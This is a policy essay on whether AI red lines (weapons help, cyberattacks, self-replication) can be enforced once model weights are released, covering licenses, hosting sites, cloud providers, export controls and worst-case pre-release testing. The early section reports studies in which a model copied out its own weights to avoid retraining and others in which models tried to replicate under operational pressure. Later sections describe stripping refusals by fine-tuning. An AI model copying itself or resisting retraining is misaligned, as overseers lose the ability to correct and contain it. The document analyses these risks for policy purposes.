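When a person orders a model to copy itself, the result is much like a computer worm, a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine. This still crosses the IDAIS red line, which requires both human approval and human assistance, because the person approved the copying but did not assist. The argument holds for copying on command in much the same way as for weapons, since refusals are the main safeguard inside the model.

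### Copying without an order

For a system that starts copying itself, however, the argument's second step looks wrong, because a model may have no tendency to do so. Removing its refusals would make it more obedient, which is different from giving it a tendency to copy itself.

Experiments have led a model to copy out its own weights under special conditions. Greenblatt and colleagues, cited by Air and colleagues, trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. AISI, by contrast, had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests by the end of 2025, although models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

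Replication may also fall between an ordered and a spontaneous act, when a person sets a task for which copying happens to be useful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which an agent has to keep an online service running while an automatic process keeps shutting parts of it down. Making more copies is one way to do this, though nobody asked for it. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure of this general kind.

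Open release seems most likely to matter for self-replication. The fifth step of the argument rests on the assumption that someone with the weights wants to cross the line. For replication, a careless user may be enough, if they give a capable agent a long task, broad access and no supervision. The provider of a hosted model could notice the unusual activity and cut the agent off. With a downloaded model, that job falls to the careless user and, once the agent has copied itself to someone else's machine, to that machine's owner.

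The evidence for this danger is still limited and comes from laboratories. Yet AI companies have become less strict about replication as models have become better at it. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards, but that the 2026 version no longer lists it as one. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

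### The three lines compared

| | Weapons | Cyberattack | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the line | An answer that gives real help | A series of actions that does serious damage | A working copy on another machine, made without human approval and help |
| What holds a hosted model back | Refusals, filters and account checks | Mostly filters, account checks and monitoring | The provider's hold on the weights, as well as refusals and monitoring |
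| What open-weight models can do now | Answer many sensitive questions, with uncertain practical value | Break into weakly defended simulated networks, roughly four to seven months after hosted models | Copy themselves between easy test servers when told to |
| Obstacles outside the model | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill | The target's defenses and prompt updates | Finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs |
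| How the argument fares | Holds almost as written, if the model can give substantial help | Holds, although refusals are weak even before anyone removes them | Holds for copying on command; without an order, a lack of motive may matter more than any safeguard |

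## Whether users, hosting sites and cloud providers can be bound instead

Limits on release are necessary only if nobody else can uphold the red line in the developer's place. Before a released model can cause harm, a user has to download it, a site has to offer it, and, if the user doesn't own the hardware, a cloud provider has to rent it to them. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026), a commentary on AI policy, argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse.

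### Criminal law and the user

Criminal law already covers most of the harm the red lines are meant to prevent. A legislature could go further and make it a crime to ask a model for help with a pathogen, or to remove a model's refusals. But the police would still have to detect the offense, and they have no way to do that when the model runs on a private computer.

Offenders usually become visible when they do something beyond their own computers. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) doubts that dissidents could use such models to threaten Communist Party rule, because anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people online in China has to pass through several layers of identity checks and surveillance. The state can leave the models unrestricted because it watches the platforms. Ordering regulated chemicals can, to some extent, expose a terrorist in the same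 way, but someone working on a virus might do nothing noticeable until people fall ill.

Victims of a cyberattack usually notice it eventually, but the attackers may live in a country that won't extradite them, or work for its government. Self-replication is a different problem because a user who carelessly leaves an agent running may have no criminal intent. Making such users pay for the damage would probably influence companies, which have money to lose. The threat of punishment generally works best on people with jobs and reputations, but red lines on weapons exist largely because of people who don't care about either.

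### The Kimi K3 license

Developers can attach conditions to their weights through a license. The license for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, gives anyone free permission to use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model. Its main conditions are commercial. A business that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.

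Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* license restricts harmful use only by requiring users to comply with applicable laws and regulations. It doesn't prohibit removing the model's refusals. Someone who used K3 to plan a murder would breach the license as well as the law, but the added breach of contract is unlikely to deter them.

Moonshot also couldn't detect the breach. The commercial conditions don't apply to internal use, meaning use that gives nobody else access to the model or its output, so a person planning an attack alone never has to contact the company. Stricter wording would not help much, as the alleged military use of Meta's models shows.

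The condition on hosting is more promising. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the revenue threshold "comically low" and observes that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot could therefore use each agreement to require the host to filter requests, check its customers and close the accounts of those who misuse the model. But the public license doesn't commit Moonshot to require any of this, and the agreements appear to be meant to earn revenue. Small hosts can also avoid these agreements. Umans AI offers K3 without one, according to its *Kimi K3 from day zero*, presumably because its revenue is below the threshold.

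### Sites that distribute models

A site such as Hugging Face can see which models people upload and from which accounts, and it can delete the models. It could find many altered models easily, since 10a Labs found thousands from the outside. To identify models whose makers hide the changes, researchers are developing ways to trace a model's ancestry from its weights, or to mark the weights so that copies remain identifiable. The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal forensics. People can get around them with some effort, but they could still be useful. The institute thinks the main barrier is getting distribution platforms to adopt them, which a law could require.

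Tracing shows that a model descends from, say, Llama, but not whether its refusals are gone. To find that out, the site would have to run the model and ask it test questions. This takes little compute for a small model but a lot for one the size of K3, and Hugging Face has millions of models to check.

Even if the site removed every altered copy, the original would still be there, so this would stop only people who can't or won't remove the refusals themselves. To do more, the site would have to take down the original too. Casper and colleagues expect that this can make a model much less accessible, although existing copies would remain in use.

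The size of the files is not much of an obstacle. K3's weights come to 1.56 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, downloading them takes

1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^9 bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds,

or about three and a half hours, and they fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive.

### Companies that rent out the hardware

Running a very large model takes much more equipment than storing it. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, all of which must be in the chips' memory for it to answer at normal speed. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a setup guide for a popular program that runs models, lists a minimum of about 1,680 gigabytes of memory and at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with more for heavy use. Eight of the slightly older B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes in total, which Umans AI points out is too little for the weights alone.

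Google's Gemma 4 26B can run on hardware a private person can own. Its 26 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes when compressed and fit on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card, according to GMI Cloud's *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open-Source LLMs*. K3 needs about 120 times as much memory.

Webster estimates that the most capable open-weight models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Few criminals would buy that, but they could rent it. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour, and the model was ready to answer eleven minutes after the software started. A full day would cost

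24 × $64 = $1,536.

A criminal gang can afford this. But it has to find a company willing to rent it 32 chips, and governments can regulate such companies.

How much a cloud company can see depends on what it sells. Some run the model themselves and sell its replies. They receive every prompt, so they can filter requests, keep records and close accounts much as a developer can with its own hosted model, and a law could require them to. Others rent out bare machines. They know who is paying, for how many chips and for how long, but they don't normally inspect what a customer runs, so they can't tell K3 with its refusals removed from the original. They can check who their customers are before renting to them and keep records that help the police afterwards.

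Experience with American chip controls suggests how customers would get around such checks. Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips rent them instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes remote access as "a path of least resistance". Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). This is legal. The US government has the authority to restrict what foreign data centers do with American chips, but has taken few steps to use it. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would bring some remote access under export control and lead to stricter identity checks.

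Training a leading model is hard to hide from the company that owns the chips. But someone who only wants to run K3 needs just 32 chips for a night, as many legitimate customers do. They could rent the chips through a front company, with a stolen account, or from a provider in a country without checks. Rules in one country would therefore inconvenience attackers more than stop them. Rules in every country with large data centers would work much better.

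Even then, some users wouldn't need the cloud, because a server with enough ordinary memory can run a very large model without the expensive chips, though much more slowly. The delay would make a cyberattack that takes hundreds of exchanges impractical, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants a single answer about a pathogen and can wait overnight.

Cloud companies' control over any given level of ability is also temporary, because small models keep improving. If the trend Epoch AI found in 2025 continues, models that fit on a consumer graphics card will match K3's general ability within about a year of its release. They may take longer to match it at hacking, which Epoch AI didn't measure separately.

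### Builders of the software that lets a model act

Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, sees much of the danger in the harness, the software around a model that carries out an agent's commands. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face likewise thinks that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including the agent's permissions and whether it works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach.

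A law could require harness builders to make their software safe by default, so that an agent starts in a sandbox and has to ask before it logs in to another machine. But builders can't see what happens on a user's own computer, and anyone with a harness's code can remove the restrictions. Writing a new harness is also far easier than training a model. A competent programmer can produce a simple one in a day, and a coding model can do it faster. The attackers that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described in November were already using software intended for authorized security tests.

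Safe defaults would be most useful against self-replication that nobody ordered, because the user is careless rather than hostile, and careless people tend to leave settings alone. If the agent runs in a sandbox by default, the user has to deliberately change that setting before the agent can install a copy of itself elsewhere. Some users will change it because sandboxes are inconvenient. Requiring safe defaults would make little difference for weapons, since a model can give dangerous instructions without any harness.

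### Export controls and the June 2026 directive

Export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go to foreigners, give governments another way to reach these companies. Khawam, who advised on them as a lawyer at the US State Department, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that they can still work once a model's weights are public, "but only at the right chokepoints".

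The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was an export control. The Commerce Department told the company it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, both hosted models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

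Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributes the order to a jailbreak that someone had shown to the government. Anthropic thought the jailbreak too narrow to justify a recall, because the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government dropped the license requirement on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

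The directive showed how much control a government can have over a hosted model. A single letter took Fable 5 away from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people. But the directive's legal basis was shaky. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The letter also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

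An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains that it is a stretch to call access to a hosted model a release of technology, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights. Someone who downloads K3 does receive the technology, so the download fits the traditional idea of an export much better. But US export rules have long excluded certain information and software that is already public. The Commerce Department's first attempt to control weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered only certain advanced closed-weight models. Gomes notes that this left most open-source development outside the controls, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

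Changing the law would not let anyone shut off K3 the way Anthropic could shut off its own model. Moonshot could close its own service and delete K3's download page, but it could not shut off copies that people had already downloaded. Moonshot is also a Chinese company, so an American order could reach it only indirectly.

The best remaining way for American law to restrict K3 may be through the agreements that Moonshot's own license requires. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, finds it unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit plain downloads, which might count as an exempt transfer of information. Interconnected argues that the license agreements are easier to restrict. A contract between Moonshot and an American cloud company is a transaction, and the government can block transactions with foreign adversaries or put a company on a sanctions list.

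But using those powers could make a red line harder to keep. American cloud companies, the hosts that American regulators could most easily require to filter and monitor K3, would have to stop offering it. Their customers could move to a foreign host or run the model themselves. Notebookcheck observes that people who reach Chinese models through American companies would still be using the same model by a different route.

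The measures under discussion in July had a different aim. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that, to protect investment in American models, the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which would limit their release.

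### Which red lines these duties could keep

Duties on users, hosts and cloud companies would do least to enforce the red line on weapons. If a model that fits on a home computer can give substantial help, its user doesn't need any of the companies that a government could regulate. If only the largest models can give that help, identity checks at cloud companies would keep many individuals from using them, but not a patient person with a big enough server. It is unclear which is true of today's models.

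Controls on cloud providers are more promising against cyberattacks. A long attack with one of the strongest open-weight models takes hours on fast chips, so a criminal who has to rent them from a company that checks its customers would risk being refused or leaving a trail. State-sponsored groups can buy their own hardware or use a friendly provider, but identity checks and monitoring would probably still reduce attacks by ordinary criminals.

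Safe default settings could prevent many cases of accidental self-replication. They would do little against someone who orders a model to copy itself, because the open-weight model that did this best in Palisade Research's tests runs on a single rented GPU. Cloud companies have a better chance of noticing the copies, because each copy needs a machine with suitable chips, and a customer whose machines are suddenly busy has a reason to complain. That could slow the spread, but the model would already have crossed the red line by making the first copy.

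The argument that release must be limited because developers cannot enforce red lines afterward is therefore weakest for cyberattacks that use models too large to run quickly outside a data center. Cloud companies could take over part of that enforcement for perhaps a year, if enough of them participate. For smaller models, nobody downstream can reliably stop a determined user, and the developer controls every copy only until it publishes the weights.

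## How a behavioral red line becomes a rule about release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't promise that the model will never help anyone make a biological weapon. It can promise to keep back any model that is able to give such help. To hold developers to that promise, a regulator has to turn a ban on certain answers into a condition that the developer meets before anyone downloads the model. For biological weapons, the condition might read:

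> No developer may publish a model's weights until testers have removed its refusals, spent up to $5 million adapting it for harm, and found that it still falls well short of giving a novice substantial help with a known biological weapon.

This rule is much longer than "no help with biological weapons" because it needs a capability threshold ("substantial help"), a worst-case evaluation (the $5 million of tampering) and a margin for error ("well short"). It also needs a decision rule for models that fail the test or come close.

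### Setting the threshold and choosing the attacker

OpenAI's safety policy has a similar threshold. The company rates a model's biological capability as High if the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" toward creating known biological threats. *Counterfactual* means compared with what the same people could do without the model. OpenAI estimates this mostly from written tests of related skills, such as finding the mistake in a lab procedure, and then makes a judgment.

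Concordia AI and Z.ai argue in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that capability thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They want developers to weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables, and how well society could withstand the harm. The threshold can therefore move as society's defenses improve. A model that is too dangerous today might be acceptable once every company that sells synthetic DNA screens its orders. This approach is sensible, but the framework calls for a "holistic judgment" and attaches no numbers to the four considerations, so a developer eager to publish can justify release by being optimistic about society's defenses.

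The evaluation depends on how strong an attacker the testers imitate. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, who rely on tools and jailbreaks made by others, from skilled developers, professional teams, and organizations with resources comparable to the model's own developer. The test has to match the most capable group that might share its work, including groups that mean no harm. The kind of person likely to want a weapon is probably not a professional team, but if such a team strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users have it too.

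Even a well-funded test only approximates the worst case. Attackers can fine-tune a model, edit its weights directly, merge it with another model or combine these methods, and no tester can try every combination. Such a test still gives a much better estimate of the danger than a test of the model as released.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The fullest published example comes from OpenAI's preparations to release gpt-oss-120b, its most capable open-weight model, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers had typically reported how often the released version of a model refuses unsafe requests. A determined attacker would modify the model, so the OpenAI team built a modified version itself before the release.

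The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could collect specialist data but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Someone who could would have little need for gpt-oss. The team also used OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers would have.

Wallace and colleagues first trained the model not to refuse unsafe requests, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a computer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They gave high scores to answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general tests of ability.

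The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They trained one version on biology questions, letting it use a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept harder challenges out of the training for use in the final test.

On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A developer that tested only the version it planned to publish would have recorded no ability on these questions.

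Other biology results were more reassuring. The retrained model remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. It also scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on every in-house biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. On four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than an open-weight DeepSeek model that also had a browser.

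The hacking practice raised scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and no model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its scores. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

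Less than a year after the hacking result, Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack on a company network. The networks were different, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but a regulator that had treated the 2025 finding as representative of open-weight models in general would have been badly out of date.

### Absolute and marginal risk

In the document it published with gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High. OpenAI also answered no to the second question, because on most of the tests at least one existing open-weight model scored nearly as well.

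The second question is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. This matters because withholding a model achieves little if attackers can download another that is just as good. But a rule based only on marginal risk can let risk build up over successive releases. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the best one already available, and regulators regard three points as insignificant. After ten releases, the best model scores 30 points higher than at the start, though no release broke the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this drift and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

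The same objection applies to the lowest tier of DeepSeek's framework, which covers any model weaker than the strongest open-weight one. If the strongest model already crosses a red line, the rule permits the release of weaker models that also cross it.

It is also hard to compare a new model fairly with existing ones. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be harmful but tested the competing open-weight models without retraining them, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. For a decision about gpt-oss, this erred on the side of caution because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

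### What outside reviewers could and couldn't check

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Their training data was fairly small, they gave the model only basic tools, and they did not put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests measured harmless skills that an attacker would need, rather than harmful work. They left out self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far from the threshold. The study therefore offers a method for the red lines on weapons and cyberattack, but not for the one on self-replication.

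METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the plan before the release (METR, 2025). OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, and METR counts eight. The changes improved the test. For example, OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA, a biology test whose earlier version had overestimated the models' performance.

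That correction mattered because o3, the hosted model OpenAI used for comparison, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, according to METR. The exception was ProtocolQA. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so the reasoning was roughly that gpt-oss was safe to publish because it was no better than o3, and o3 was safe because it fell short in at least one important skill. The margin below High may have been small, since less than a month before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating another hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

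Outsiders can't tell how far the model was below the High threshold, because OpenAI has not published the scores at which a model becomes High. When METR pressed for them, the company said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share or explain them. When a company sets its own threshold, keeps it secret and announces that its model is below it, the public has little more than the company's word. This is a larger weakness than any flaw in the experiments, and a law could easily fix it by requiring companies to publish their thresholds, provided that doing so doesn't help attackers.

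METR's mandate also did not cover attackers with more money than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. The start-up means no harm and has good reason to make the model better at biology. It may be a more realistic danger than a terrorist group with a few million dollars to spend on computing.

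### How much room to leave for error

Testers can miss a dangerous ability that someone with a new idea finds a year later. The provider of a hosted model can test it again and withdraw it if the result is bad. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, tools or form of release. This is good advice for the next model, but it does nothing about weights that people already have.

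A simple calculation shows why this calls for a stricter rule. Suppose that a model passes its test although it actually has a dangerous ability. It then causes harm at a rate of *h* per month until someone stops it, *T* months later. If the chance that the test missed the ability is *p*, the expected harm is

*p* × *h* × *T*.

The following numbers are illustrative. Let *p* be 6% and *h* be 100 units of harm a month. The provider of a hosted model notices the problem and withdraws it after one month, so *T* = 1. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, but after two years it may be so outdated, or defenses so much better, that it no longer adds much to what attackers can do, so let *T* = 24.

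Hosted model: 0.06 × 100 × 1 = 6

Open-weight model: 0.06 × 100 × 24 = 144

The same test, with the same chance of error, leaves 24 times as much expected harm. To bring the open-weight model down to 6, the chance of a miss would have to fall to

6 ÷ (100 × 24) = 0.25%.

A requirement that is 24 times stricter need not rule out many more models. Suppose that the errors in a test follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. A model that scores about 8 points below the danger level then has a 6% chance of truly being above it. At about 14 points below, the chance is 0.25%. The required margin less than doubles because large errors are rare on a bell curve. They are probably more common in practice, since a new way of using a model can suddenly raise its performance a great deal. Nobody has enough experience to say how often that happens, so a prudent regulator would ask for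 a margin of more than 14 points.

The factor of 24 depends on assumptions that could be wrong in either direction. A host might take six months to notice a problem, which would cut the ratio to four. But the host's filters would block some of the harm in the meantime, and if they blocked nine-tenths of it, the ratio would rise from 24 to 240. Testers are also probably more likely to miss a problem in an open-weight model, since they have to anticipate everything that people might do to the weights.

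For a weapon that could start an epidemic, it makes more sense to ask how likely a single disaster is than how much harm builds up. If a dangerous model carries a 1% chance of disaster each month, the chance over 24 months is

1 − 0.99^24 ≈ 21%,

compared with 1% if a host withdraws the model after the first month. Here too, the open-weight model is roughly 20 times as dangerous. The host's advantage is smaller, as with jailbreaks, if one answer is all the attacker needs.

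The calculation shows that a test good enough for a hosted model is not good enough for an open-weight one. This doesn't mean developers should withhold the open-weight model, because the formula counts only harm, and a model that nobody can withdraw also stays useful for longer.

### What to do with the result

Concordia AI and Z.ai sort models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or delay the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. A model is green only if its residual risk is acceptable even after other people have maliciously fine-tuned it, so its refusals alone can't qualify it.

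Most of the difficult decisions will concern yellow models. A host's filters and account checks would no longer apply once the weights were published, so the framework suggests releasing these models in stages. The developer first gives access to a small group of vetted researchers, then perhaps offers a hosted version, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Casper and colleagues value partial access for the same reason, since it lets developers watch for unexpected uses and change their plans while they still can.

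In the formula, a staged release reduces *p*, because more people have looked for problems, and it may reduce *h*, because defenders have had time to prepare. It doesn't change *T*. If the last stage is full publication, the developer ends up with no more control than if it had published on the first day.

The framework's main example is GLM-5.3, Z.ai's model for finding software vulnerabilities. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This was better than publishing them immediately. But Z.ai helped write the framework that praises it, and the account of the release doesn't mention any result that would have led the company to withhold the weights. A stage is useful as a safeguard only if the developer is prepared to stop there. It also has to last long enough for someone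 to act on bad results, and the four days between the government assessment of Kimi K3 and the publication of its weights were probably too short for that.

A developer could stop permanently at an intermediate stage and let only approved users download the weights. Universities could then do research that requires direct access to the weights, while the general public would have to use a hosted version. However, one careless or dishonest user could post the files, making the model open-weight even though the developer had not decided to release it openly. This arrangement suits a model if losing control of it would be unfortunate but not catastrophic.

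Another option is to publish a version that never learned the dangerous material and keep the full version on the company's servers. The decision rule should require the published version to pass the same worst-case evaluation, including attempts to teach it the missing material, because filtering the training data may not make a model less capable. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of certain biology data used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues then compared it with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology. Under a rule that treated filtering as sufficient, OpenAI would have received credit for a precaution that had no visible effect.

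The remaining option is to withhold the weights. The developer can still sell access to the model, subject to whatever safeguards regulators require of a host, so even this is much less drastic than banning the model. If a model is found to belong in the red zone only after release, the framework can rely only on others, such as platforms and defenders, to respond.

### Checking weights that are already public

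Open release makes outside testing much easier. In The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue that this makes open-weight models a promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China. Anyone in either country can download the weights and test whether they meet a standard. Neither government has to trust the other's word or give inspectors access to its laboratories, as it would with a hosted model.

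One objection is that the test comes too late. By the time American researchers find that a Chinese model can help with a pathogen, or Chinese researchers find the same of an American model, copies have already spread widely. For that model, the finding mainly helps defenders, and perhaps hosting sites willing to take it down.

Tests run after release could still help to enforce a rule on release. If developers have to publish their evaluation results along with the weights, other researchers can repeat the evaluations and are likely to find out which developers cheated or were careless. Those developers can then be fined or lose the right to certify their own next model. These penalties can't undo a release, but they make the next violation riskier. They would deter a company that expects to release more models, but not one that is about to go bankrupt.

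It also follows from Loke and Casper's point that violations of an international agreement limiting release would be very easy to detect. No one can secretly publish weights for the whole world to download, whereas a government can train a dangerous model in secret. It is harder to agree in advance on what counts as too dangerous. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group that could draw up shared standards and might eventually move on to red lines.

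Outsiders can prevent harm from the model itself only if they get the weights before the public does. Concordia AI and Z.ai call for auditors to have full access before release, because testers who can only send prompts cannot simulate someone who alters the weights. For governments that distrust each other, this early access would bring back much of the problem that public weights avoid.

### Rules that already exist

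Several companies and governments have adopted or proposed rules that could affect a model's release. These rules differ in what triggers them, what they test, and whether they could stop a developer from publishing the model.

| Rule | Trigger | Test | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Thresholds that each company sets for severe risks | The company's own risk assessment | Only if the company keeps its word |
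| Meta's framework (2025) | Serious help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks | Meta's own assessment | Yes, if Meta decides so |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risk, presumed above a set amount of training computation | Model evaluation and adversarial testing | Yes, in the EU market, but without advance approval |
| US executive order (June 2026) | Hacking ability above a threshold set by the National Security Agency | Classified benchmarks | No |
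| China's draft export catalogue (October 2026) | Listed AI technologies | No known test for misuse | Possibly, for transfers abroad |

At the Seoul summit, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They also agreed to consider how well their safeguards work against foreseeable misuse, which for an open-weight model should include removing its refusals. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own compliance.

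Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, came closer to a release rule. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of several catastrophic attacks, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta would stop developing it. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta then released the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against the framework, which did not commit the company to disclosing one. Outsiders could not tell whether Meta had applied the rule or whether it had worked.

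Meta has since issued an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, and seems to have become more cautious. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, consensusdrift quotes an assessment that a Meta model reached the "high risk" threshold before mitigation and "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". This may be the clearest case so far of a large developer deciding that a model was safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish. Meta could also have commercial reasons to keep its best models to itself, so this case doesn't prove that the safety rule caused the decision.

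The EU has the strongest rules of the five. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider then has to evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from these duties. The threshold is crude, because the amount of computation is a poor indicator of a model's virology knowledge, and a small model built for biology could fall below it. But developers can tell before training begins whether a model will exceed it.

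The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, contains most of the parts of a release rule. Signatories set levels of acceptable risk and may proceed only if the model stays within them. They must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed some abilities or people get around the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues add that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and therefore emphasizes pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream developers. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model can become a provider with its own duties, which would cover METR's biology start-up if it did business in Europe.

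Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. This power works on a hosted model, but it works on an openly released one only if the Commission acts before the release, and the Act doesn't require developers to wait for approval.

### The United States and China

In his executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order sets this threshold without reference to biological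 weapons or self-replication, and it expressly does not authorize a mandatory license for publishing or distributing a model.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework says nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reports that open-weight models from US companies were exempt. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know.

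Hosted models have faced tighter restrictions. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got permission for a broad launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that such steps amount to licensing without a statutory basis, published rules or a clear way to appeal.

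The government has delayed closed models, which their providers could have withdrawn at any time, and left out open models, which nobody can withdraw. On safety grounds, it should have done the opposite, but it may have had other reasons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than competition from Chinese models. A voluntary review would have done little about Chinese models anyway, since their developers don't need Washington's goodwill.

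China has moved in the opposite direction, apparently for reasons that have little to do with red lines. Its 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and hosted models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they focus on matters such as content control and intellectual property. The first sign of a limit on release came in July 2026. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release.

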